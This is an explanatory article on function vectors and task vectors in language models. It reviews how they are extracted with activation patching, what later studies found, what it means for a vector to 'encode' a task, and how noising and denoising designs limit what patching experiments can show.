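# What causal evidence shows that an activation vector encodes a task?

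## What are function vectors and task vectors, and how are they extracted?

Function vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that researchers copy from inside a language model while it does a task from examples, and then insert into the same model while it processes a prompt without examples. The model often then does the task. For instance, a vector taken from prompts about opposites can make a model answer "full" to a prompt that contains little more than the word "empty". Two groups found this independently. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of a few selected components called attention heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the model's whole internal state at one point in the prompt. Both groups concluded that the vector represents the task. Whether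 such experiments can support that conclusion depends on how researchers choose, insert and test the vectors.

Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" for a direction in the space of a model's weights, calculated by subtracting a pretrained model's weights from its weights after fine-tuning. Hendel and colleagues later knowingly borrowed the term for vectors of activations, the temporary values a model computes while it processes a prompt. Inserting an activation vector does not change the model's weights.

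### Inside the model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In-context learning is a model doing a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Take this prompt:

> tall → short, early → late, loud → quiet, empty →

A capable model continues with "full". The prompt contains no instruction to produce opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the three pairs. The last word, "empty", is the query. A prompt with only the query ("empty →") is a zero-shot prompt.

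The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let every word and every arrow here be one token. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that both groups studied, this vector has 4,096 numbers. It starts out as a representation of the token itself and then passes through 28 layers, each of which adds something to it. At the last position, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

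$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer, 448 in all. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Only attention heads move information between positions; the multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the final arrow. That arrow is the same token as the other three, so anything its residual stream contains about "tall → short" or "empty" must have arrived through attention heads. By the middle layers, the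 vector at the final arrow can hold information about the task, the query and perhaps already the answer, all added together, so getting a vector for the task alone requires removing the rest.

### Activation patching

Both methods draw on activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and observing the output. Activation patching takes three runs.

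The source run uses the prompt above, and the researcher stores some activation from it, say the output of one head at the final arrow. The destination run uses a prompt that does not show the task. A common choice is a shuffled-label prompt, in which the example inputs stand next to the wrong outputs:

> tall → quiet, early → short, loud → late, empty →

Here the researcher notes the probability of "full". The patched run repeats the shuffled prompt but replaces the chosen head's output at the final arrow with the stored output. All later layers then compute as usual on the altered state. Suppose the probability of "full" is 5% in the destination run and 12% in the patched run (invented figures). Both runs use the same weights and prompt, so the replacement caused the rise of seven percentage points.

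Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, explain the method with a similar antonym prompt and call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted", the usual names in the literature. The stored activation can range from one head's output to the whole residual stream at a position, and it can be an average over many source runs.

### The function vector of Todd and colleagues

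In a cruder first experiment, Todd and colleagues averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a vector with a stronger effect, they then looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last position.

First they ran the model on 100 prompts for one task, each with ten examples, using only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer highest. They averaged each head's output at the last token over the prompts, which gave one average per head and task. Because the queries differ from prompt to prompt, most of what a head contributes about any one query cancels in the average. What remains is what the prompts have in common, which includes the task but also the prompt format and the type of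 word used as an answer.

Then they scored the heads by activation patching. They ran the model on 25 shuffled-label prompts per task, replaced one head's output with its average for that task, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A head's score is the mean rise over all prompts and tasks. For GPT-J they used 18 tasks on which the model, given examples, did better than a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer.

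The vector for GPT-J uses the ten highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the total. For most tasks, adding heads beyond about ten brought little further gain. The vectors for larger models use more heads: 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B. GPT-J's selected heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and at the last token they attend mostly to the example outputs ("short", "late" and "quiet" in the prompt above).

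The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the task averages $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ of the heads in the selected set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues justify summing over heads from different layers by noting that every head adds its output to the same residual stream, so all the outputs are vectors in one space. The set $\mathcal{A}$ is also the same for every task, so the antonym vector and the English-to-French vector come from the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs.

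To use the vector, they ran the model on a new prompt such as "empty →" and added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 in GPT-J). Unlike the patching that selected the heads, this step adds to the model's state without removing anything. The remaining layers then ran normally. An answer counted as correct if the most probable next token was the first token of the expected word.

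### The task vector of Hendel and colleagues

Hendel and colleagues came to the problem from statistical learning theory, where a learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns the parameters of a function. They asked whether in-context learning splits up in the same way. If $T$ is the model, $S$ the set of examples and $x$ the query, the hypothesis is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

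Here $\mathcal{A}$ (unrelated to the set of heads above) is a learning step that turns the examples into a vector $\theta$ without using the query, and $f$ is a step that applies $\theta$ to the query without access to the examples. They proposed that the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ at the final arrow and that the later layers apply it.

In an ordinary run neither separation holds. The early layers at the final arrow can draw on the query, and the late layers can still draw on the examples. The recipe removes each dependence in turn. To get a vector that does not depend on the real query, they put a dummy query at the end of the examples:

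> tall → short, early → late, loud → quiet, brave →

The task vector is the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. It still contains some information about "brave", but that information doesn't help in answering "empty". Blocking attention to the query altogether reduced accuracy.

In the second step, they ran the model on "empty →" alone to keep the examples out. At layer $L$ they replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector, then let the remaining layers run. This deletes any information about "empty" that the early layers had moved to the arrow, so the later layers have to read the query again from its own position, which the intervention doesn't change. It also means that any token can stand in place of the arrow. A function vector is added to the residual stream, which keeps the earlier contents in place, so the later layers don't have to read the query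 again.

The task vector is simpler to extract than the function vector. It requires only one prompt and no scoring of attention heads, and the only setting to choose is the layer $L$, which Hendel and colleagues picked by accuracy on a separate development set. But it contains everything in the residual stream at that point, including contributions unrelated to the task.

### What the first experiments found

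Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on two kinds of uninformative prompts, shuffled-label and zero-shot. The main comparison covers six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled-label accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
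| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, none | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector added | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore the share of those queries that it also answers correctly with the vector. Todd and colleagues also tested GPT-J without this filter and found similar results, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks.

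The zero-shot column is more informative because a shuffled-label prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer wanted. This helps explain why GPT-J gets 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts with no intervention, and even the plain average of the residual stream does well on them. With no examples, that average adds only four points, while the function vector adds 52, so selecting heads made most of the difference in that setting. These figures are means across tasks, and results vary widely between tasks. In a further zero-shot test on GPT-J, the function vector reached 83.2% on capitals and 48.2% on antonyms, but only 19.7% on the past tense.

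Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks with one-token answers, including letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, on seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. Their procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models without the vector reached 10 to 20%. The results again varied by task. On antonyms, GPT-J was right 43% of the time from the bare query and arrow, 68% with the task vector and 78% with real examples, so the vector had less room to improve accuracy than the averages suggest. On changing capital letters to lowercase, GPT-J went from 0% without the vector to 46% with it, compared with 100% with examples. The task vector sometimes gave higher accuracy than the examples it came from. On naming the next letter of the alphabet, GPT-J got every item right with the vector and 86% with the examples.

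Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts whose examples showed a different task. In three such pairings, the models did the vector's task in 77 to 95% of cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the model relies mainly on the vector even when it has access to examples.

The two papers drew different conclusions from these results. Todd and colleagues concluded that a small number of heads "transport a compact representation of the demonstrated task". In their account, the vector triggers later layers to carry out the task rather than carrying it out itself, much as a reference to a function lets a computer program call it. They add that function vectors are not yet a complete account of in-context learning (ICL). Hendel and colleagues made a claim about the process as a whole: "ICL functions by compressing a given training set into a single task vector". In the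 body of the paper, they more cautiously call their two-step split a good empirical approximation. They also acknowledge that they studied simple tasks and did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. The accuracies establish that inserting the vector changes what the model does, but not the broader claims about what the model itself does with its examples.

### Later models and later recipes

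In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) later tested both recipes much more widely, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models included GPT-J, Pythia, several generations of Llama, Mistral, Qwen 2 and 2.5, OLMo, Amber and Falcon 3, plus Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 for function vectors only. For each pairing of a model with one of 11 word tasks, they compared zero-shot accuracy under the vector with ordinary accuracy from five examples. Task vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 35% of the pairings. Function vectors did so in 20% with settings close to the original ones, and in 52% after a search over the layer, the number of heads and a multiplier on the vector. Ten or twenty heads were not always enough, and in one Mistral model the function vector for capitals of countries had no effect until it contained 128 heads.

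The recipes therefore work in many models, but a success in GPT-J is a poor guide to the next model. The kind of task matters as well. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, ran both recipes on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, as baselines for a method of their own. These are some of their accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

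| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Translation | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 68.8% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 76.6% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 90.8% |

Both vectors work nearly as well as the examples on tasks where one simple rule covers every input. They fall well short on reversal, where each part of the output depends on the details of the input. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the form of the intervention, which uses the same vector for every query. Results are unstable even on translation, where the function vector scored 0% and the task vector 43.8% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

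Other researchers have applied the head-scoring step to a range of models and prompts. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, located function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, the smallest with 70 million parameters. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated the original procedure on Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. They then adapted it to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", replacing the shuffled examples with irrelevant text. Opiełka and colleagues scored heads in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, using plain English, foreign-language and multiple-choice prompts.

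In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate function vector for each prompt in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, summing the selected heads' outputs on that prompt without averaging across prompts. To measure what each example contributes, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the query, and extracted a vector for each example in turn. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors came close to the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Inserting the sum into zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the full vector's effect. In the antonym prompt, for example, "tall → short" and "early → late" each produce their own vector, and the heads roughly add these vectors together.

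Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, instead chose candidate heads in three Pythia models by how much each head's direct contribution to the answer depends on the example labels. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, does not select heads. Nadaf computes a function vector as the average residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with examples, minus the average over 15 zero-shot prompts, and adds it at whichever layer and strength work best in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. This vector is closer to the plain average that Todd and colleagues started from than to what they named a function vector, so a result about "function vectors" in one paper may not hold for those in another.

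## What is being claimed when a vector is said to encode a task?

Researchers use "encode" to make several different claims about task-inducing vectors, which are activation vectors that make a model do a task when inserted. In their first experiment, Todd and colleagues used the plain average of the residual stream, and they took its modest success to suggest that this average encodes the antonym task. The same inference is still common. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites their work, among others, for the idea that successful steering suggests properties are encoded along single directions.

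In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*) examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. A reader could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the method had shown. "Encodes" was one of the typical verbs, although they allow that some authors use it by convention and mean nothing stronger.

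### Five claims

The word "encode" can stand for at least five claims. The weakest is steerability, which means that inserting the vector changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. This claim is false if the model does the task no better with the vector than without it on queries that were not used to make the vector.

Specificity is the further claim that the change depends on this vector and is particular to this task. It would be false if an equal-norm control (a vector of the same length but a different direction) worked just as well, or if an antonym vector produced synonyms as readily as antonyms.

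Mediation means that task information passes through the vector or component in question when the model runs unedited on real examples. If researchers remove that information and the model does the task as well as before, that is evidence against mediation, though another component may have compensated. Successful insertion is not enough to establish mediation, because an inserted vector may trigger the task in a way the model doesn't normally use.

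A vector has task content if its effects follow the named task rather than a correlated cue, an answer list or a similar task. To refute a claim of task content, researchers have to separate the task from the cue and find that the model's behaviour follows the cue. For example, if a vector from English-to-French prompts made the model continue an English sentence in French instead of translating it, the vector's content would be something like "French" rather than "translate into French".

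The strongest claim, rule-following use, is that later layers compute with the vector's value as the task's rule requires. For example, the task might be to move a letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. If the vector holds that number, changing it from 3 to 5 should change the answer for "b" from "e" to "g", and the answer for "k" from "n" to "p". If the answers change in some other way, the claim is false.

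| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Steerability | Higher accuracy with the vector than without it, on new queries |
| Specificity | Much weaker effects from equal-norm controls, including other tasks' vectors, and little increase in the answers to other tasks |
| Mediation | In prompts with real examples, removing the component's task information lowers accuracy, and swapping in another task's information shifts the answers towards that task |
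| Task content | Behaviour that follows the task when its usual cues (format, answer words, similar tasks) favour a different answer |
| Rule-following use | Edits to the vector's value that change the answers to many queries exactly as the rule predicts |

These claims are ordered only roughly by strength, because a later claim doesn't always imply an earlier one. A component can mediate a task even if inserting its output into another prompt has no effect, for instance because several other components have to change at the same time.

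### Parameters or trigger

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. both describe their vectors as representing a task, but they mean different things. For Hendel et al., the vector holds the parameters of a function from a hypothesis class, a set of functions that share a form and differ only in their parameters. Linear classifiers, for example, all have the form $h(x;\theta) = \theta \cdot x$, and learning one means choosing $\theta$. Hendel et al. propose that the later layers of a language model define such a class, and that the examples in the prompt select one function by fixing $\theta$.

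For Todd and colleagues, the vector works like a function reference: it selects a procedure that the model's weights already contain.

On either account the weights supply a great deal. No vector made from five pairs of countries and capitals can contain the capitals of countries that the prompt didn't mention. The accounts differ in how much the vector specifies, and this leads to different predictions:

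| Situation | If the vector holds parameters | If the vector is a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The examples teach a rule for which the model has no stored procedure | The vector carries the rule to a new prompt | The vector fails, even if the examples succeed |
| A researcher inserts a vector halfway between "three places forward" and "five places forward" | The model may move letters four places | The model does one of the two tasks, or neither |
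| Later layers still need the examples | The account is wrong | The account can still be right |

The last row follows from the wider scope of the claim by Hendel and colleagues, which covers in-context learning as a whole.

Some evidence from Nadaf favours the trigger account. Across 12 tasks, vectors worked best where the model could already do the task without examples. The correlation between accuracy with the vector and accuracy without examples was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. On hypernyms (naming the category a word belongs to), accuracy with the vector was 90% in the base version of Gemma 2 and under 9% in the base version of Llama 3.1. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and do not teach new ones. However, the zero-shot prompts in these experiments named the task, as in "The opposite of … is". The model may have been able to give some of the correct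 answers without the vector, which would produce a correlation on either account.

### From insertion to representation

The step from "inserting the vector produces the task" to "the vector represents the task" has five premises:

1. The researcher computed the vector from the model's activations on prompts that show the task. This holds by construction.
2. Inserting the vector into prompts that do not show the task makes the model do it. Experiments can establish this directly.
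3. The vector has this effect because of the information it contains about the task. Since it also contains whatever else the prompts have in common, this needs separate evidence.
4. The model uses the same information in the same way when it does the task from examples. Insertion cannot show this, because the researcher, not the model, put the vector there.
5. Anything that carries information about a task and leads the model to do the task in this way represents the task. This is a philosophical premise, not an experimental result.

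Joshi and colleagues find a similar gap in research on steering. They sort evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about particular cases. Adding a vector at various strengths and watching the output change gives evidence of the second kind. It shows that the vector is a "control handle", but not that the model represents the concept, which would require the vector to correspond to an internal variable the model uses to compute its answer. The vector could instead combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

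A successful insertion has at least five possible explanations other than the vector encoding the task. The vector could bias the model towards likely answers, encode a similar task, supply a format cue, change the activations so much that the model falls back on a default behaviour, or point to the task without containing it.

A vector with an answer bias only makes certain words more likely. If it raises the probability of every capital city, the model can answer "Paris" for France because it already associates the two. To test a version of this idea, Todd and colleagues converted each function vector into word probabilities, as the model does with its final residual stream. The most probable words for the capitals vector were all capitals, such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok". They then constructed new vectors to match only the 100 most probable words. The new vector reached 58.1% accuracy on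 capitals, about 70% of the original's accuracy, but only 4.8% on antonyms, a tenth of the original's. A list of likely answers may therefore explain much of the effect on capitals, but very little of it on antonyms. Nadaf also found vectors with over 90% accuracy whose most probable words made no sense together. However, converting a vector into word probabilities detects only the words it promotes directly, so this method would miss a bias that arises in later layers.

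Alternatively, the vector may make the model perform a broader or neighbouring task that gives the same answers on the test. Todd and colleagues added their English-to-French vector to a prompt asking for a synonym of "link". GPT-J answered "lien" and then continued in French. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector had captured more than the one-word task in the examples, but a vector for "write in French" would have the same effect. Tasks can also overlap in much less obvious ways. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found that another task's vector worked as well as the right one in one of the two models tested.

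Examples also show the form of the answer, such as a single word after an arrow. A model may fail on a bare query because nothing in the prompt calls for a one-word answer, and the vector may supply only that format cue. A format cue can't explain why a model gives antonyms and not synonyms, but it is a more plausible explanation of the vector's effect where the prompt already names the task, as in Nadaf's experiments.

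Another possibility is that the vector is so large that it forces the model into some default behaviour that happens to give the right answers. The vector's size can be compared with the natural scale, which is the size of the activation difference that occurs when the model itself goes from not doing the task to doing it. The effective vectors in the experiments of Shih and colleagues were 77 and 26 times that size. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts the residual stream in a state that no prompt can produce, but this is less informative than the vector's size. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of states, and even a tiny edit would nearly always lead to a state outside that set.

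The vector could also be an arbitrary pointer that contains no description of the task. It might start the antonym procedure only because later layers happen to respond to it that way, much as a telephone number reaches a person without describing them. The comparison with function references is close to this view, but Todd and colleagues also found some structure that arbitrary labels would lack. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% with a function vector extracted from examples of the task itself. The same arithmetic mostly failed for antonyms (7%) and French translation (6%), so the evidence against an arbitrary pointer covers only some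 tasks.

### Criteria for representation

Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, which makes it trivially true that a task vector is one. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

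- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of a particular input.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and proposes a test for each. An experiment can approximate the ideal test more or less closely, so it can support a claim of representation more or less strongly.

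To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the property $Z$ from the activation $h$. Success on new inputs shows that the two share enough mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. In the case of task vectors, $Z$ is the task that a prompt shows. A single fixed vector has no mutual information with $Z$, because it is the same whatever the task. Whether "the antonym vector" contains information about the task is therefore a question about how it differs from the activations that other tasks produce in the same place. Hendel and colleagues made such a comparison in LLaMA 7B. They extracted 50 vectors per task, varying the examples and the dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than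 vectors for different tasks.

The test for use removes the information about the property, leaves other information unchanged and checks whether the output gets worse in an expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" (99%) or "are" (1%). If the model uses information about singular and plural, removing it should bring both words towards 50%. A switch to "was" (99%) and "were" (1%) would not show that the model uses this information. For the antonym task, removing the task information should leave the information about the query intact. After "empty", the model might divide its probability between "full", "vacant" and "vide", but it should not produce unrelated words.

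*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a probe can recover a variable that has no causal connection to the model's output. Nadaf reports a seemingly opposite result in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, where a vector steered the model although a direct readout of the residual stream almost never found the right answer at any layer. This doesn't show that the vectors lack information about the task, because the readout tested for the answer rather than the task and was taken from runs without the vector.

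Misrepresentation can explain a model's mistakes. Suppose a prompt shows antonym pairs, but the model answers "vacant" to "empty". A researcher then edits the activation so that probes identify the task as antonyms, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model now answers "full", the original activation misrepresented the task. *Causal abstraction*, which matches parts of a network to variables in a simpler causal model, can explain mistakes in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that gives a wrong label partly because an internal state misrepresents two different inputs as the same.

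Ordinary insertion experiments don't test for misrepresentation, because a zero-shot prompt shows no task that an activation could misrepresent. Hendel and colleagues came closer to such a test when they inserted one task's vector into a prompt for another. However, they replaced the whole residual stream at one position, so they may have changed much more than the task information.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to information and use but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. Yetman replies that success also depends on how a system uses a representation. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map on which only the highways are correct. This is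 a good argument against explaining every failure by misrepresentation, because a model may have the right task vector for producing antonyms and still fail because it hasn't learned the antonym of a particular word. It is a weaker argument against requiring that misrepresentation be possible, since the second driver's map does misrepresent the side streets.

### Whether control is enough

On a more practical view, a vector encodes a task in the only sense that matters if inserting it reliably makes the model do the task, and none of these further conditions is necessary. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) comes close to this position when it describes steering as a causal intervention that targets specific variables and has predictable effects. Joshi and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability research by its success on well-chosen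 practical tasks rather than by measures of internal structure. The practical view is attractive because an experiment can directly settle whether a vector "encodes" a task, without any theory of content. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts is evidence of success on others only if it rules out explanations under which the vector would fail on the other prompts. A vector that supplies a format cue may score as well as one that supplies the task until the format changes. Anyone who calls the control reliable is therefore already assuming something about what the vector contains.

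Yetman objects that such a broad notion makes the word "representation" empty. A map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk, but someone who uses it that way is not using its information about the city. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that researchers call almost any state a representation if it is causally relevant to the processing.

Defining "encodes" as "controls" is reasonable as long as no further conclusion depends on the word. But Hendel and colleagues also conclude that in-context learning works by compressing the examples into one vector, which even perfectly reliable control would not establish.

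Shih and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of control. They set out three interpretations of an edit that changes a model's answer, with a test for each:

| Interpretation | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output effect | Apply the edit at the final output stage | The edit changes the answer directly |
| Downstream control | Apply the edit before later layers and check whether behaviour changes | Later computation responds to the edit |
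| Computational state | Write in a different value, vary the next operation and check the state that results | The model uses the new value according to the variable's rule |

Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5, and a researcher changes the internal value to 7. If the model uses this value as its total, "add 2" should now give 9, and "double it" should give 14. An edit that only made "9" more likely would produce the expected answer to the first instruction but not the second.

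Direct output effects and downstream control are both forms of steerability, while computational state corresponds to rule-following use. The table does not cover specificity, mediation or task content, so an edit can show downstream control without establishing any of them, as in a typical function-vector experiment. Such experiments vary the query, and the same vector gives "full" for "empty" and "short" for "tall". This isn't enough, because a general bias towards capital cities would also give different answers for France and Italy. Testing for computational state requires a variable whose rule the researcher knows in advance. Shih and colleagues had one in an artificial task on which they trained their own models. They had none for word tasks such as translation, so they could test only a weaker consequence of the same interpretation.

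## How does the design of a patching experiment limit what it can show?

The result of a patching experiment depends on which two prompts the researcher uses and which one they copy activations from. Using a different uninformative prompt, or copying in the opposite direction, can change which of the model's components appear important.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising means copying an activation from an informative prompt into an uninformative one. If the model then does the task, the copied activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising means copying an activation from an uninformative prompt into an informative one. If the model then stops doing the task, the activation it replaced was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Todd and colleagues scored attention heads by denoising, so their scores are evidence of sufficiency, not necessity. The same is true of the zero-shot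 accuracies reported by Todd et al. and Hendel et al.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two small imaginary circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to show that neither result implies the other. In each circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output directly.

In the AND circuit, C needs both A and B. Restoring only A or only B in the uninformative run has no effect, because the other is still in its uninformative state. Restoring C does bring the behaviour back, so denoising identifies only one of the three components. Noising identifies all three, because corrupting any of them in the informative run breaks the behaviour.

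In the OR circuit, C needs only A or B. Restoring any one of A, B or C brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds all three. Corrupting only A has no effect, because B still activates C. Corrupting only B has no effect either, because A still activates C. Noising therefore finds only C.

Suppose A and B are attention heads that bring information about English-to-French translation to the last token, and C is a later layer. In an AND arrangement, A might carry "translate" and B "French", and C needs both. In an OR arrangement, each head carries the whole task. The table gives idealised accuracies for both cases, and for a pair of heads whose contributions add up.

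| Intervention | Both heads needed (AND) | Either head enough (OR) | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one head in the uninformative prompt | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% |
| Restore both heads | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Corrupt one head in the informative prompt | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% |
| Corrupt both heads | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

Let $y(a,b)$ be the accuracy when $a$ and $b$ indicate whether the outputs of heads A and B come from the informative prompt (1) or the uninformative one (0). Denoising A measures $y(1,0) - y(0,0)$, and noising A measures $y(1,1) - y(0,1)$. The two differences are equal only if A's effect does not depend on which prompt B's output comes from.

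Todd and colleagues restored one head at a time to choose the heads for their function vectors, so a head that works only together with another gets a low score and may never enter the vector. That could be why one Mistral model tested by Da Silva and colleagues didn't respond to the capitals vector until the vector contained 128 heads, although other explanations are possible.

Noising one head at a time can miss redundant heads. Some models have backup heads, which take over a function when researchers disable the head that normally performs it. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for noising to detect.

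Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare the results of noising and denoising. They assign a connection between components to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an additive "ADDER" gate if both do. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while OR gates almost exclusively joined components with the same function. The sorting requires the two tests to select about equally many connections. If noising selects far more, some additive connections will look like parts of AND gates.

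Denoising a late component also restores the effects of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head did. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues is similar, since it contains the outputs of all earlier heads at the final arrow. Its success shows that enough information about the task has reached the arrow by layer $L$, but not which components moved it there.

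### The uninformative prompt

Patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It doesn't find a component that signals "the answer is a country", because that component does the same thing in both runs. In-context learning prompts differ in more ways:

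| Uninformative prompt | What it shares with the informative prompt | What a patch can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Presence of examples, format, inputs, set of answers | The correct pairing of inputs and answers |
| Unrelated words as answers | Presence of examples, format, inputs | The set of answers and the pairing |
| Examples of another task with the same inputs | Presence of examples, format, inputs, a consistent rule | The identity of the task, often along with its set of answers |
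| No examples | The query | Everything the examples provide |

Comparing results across prompts can separate the remaining factors. If a vector raises accuracy on queries without examples but not on prompts with another task's examples, it may supply only the format, which examples of any task would show.

Davidson and colleagues drew a similar distinction for written instructions. They used three kinds of uninformative text: instructions for other tasks, passages of real text, and random tokens about as probable as the original instruction. Instructions for another task still indicate that there is a task, so they help to find heads that respond to the particular task. Real text and random tokens don't indicate any task, so they help to find heads that respond to the presence of any task. However, the top heads differed little between the three kinds of text.

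A shuffled-label prompt can still reveal the task. Consider this one:

> France → Tokyo, Japan → Cairo, Egypt → Paris, Chile →

Every pair is wrong, but the prompt still shows countries followed by capitals. A model that has learned the capital of Chile could infer the task from that pattern.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much 12 models depend on correct pairings of inputs and labels. They used up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. Using random English words as labels lowered it by another 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. The set of labels therefore often mattered more than the pairing.

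Later results limit this conclusion. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels clearly lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested when the examples were chosen to be similar to the query. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) found that mismatched labels weaken the effect of the examples without eliminating it.

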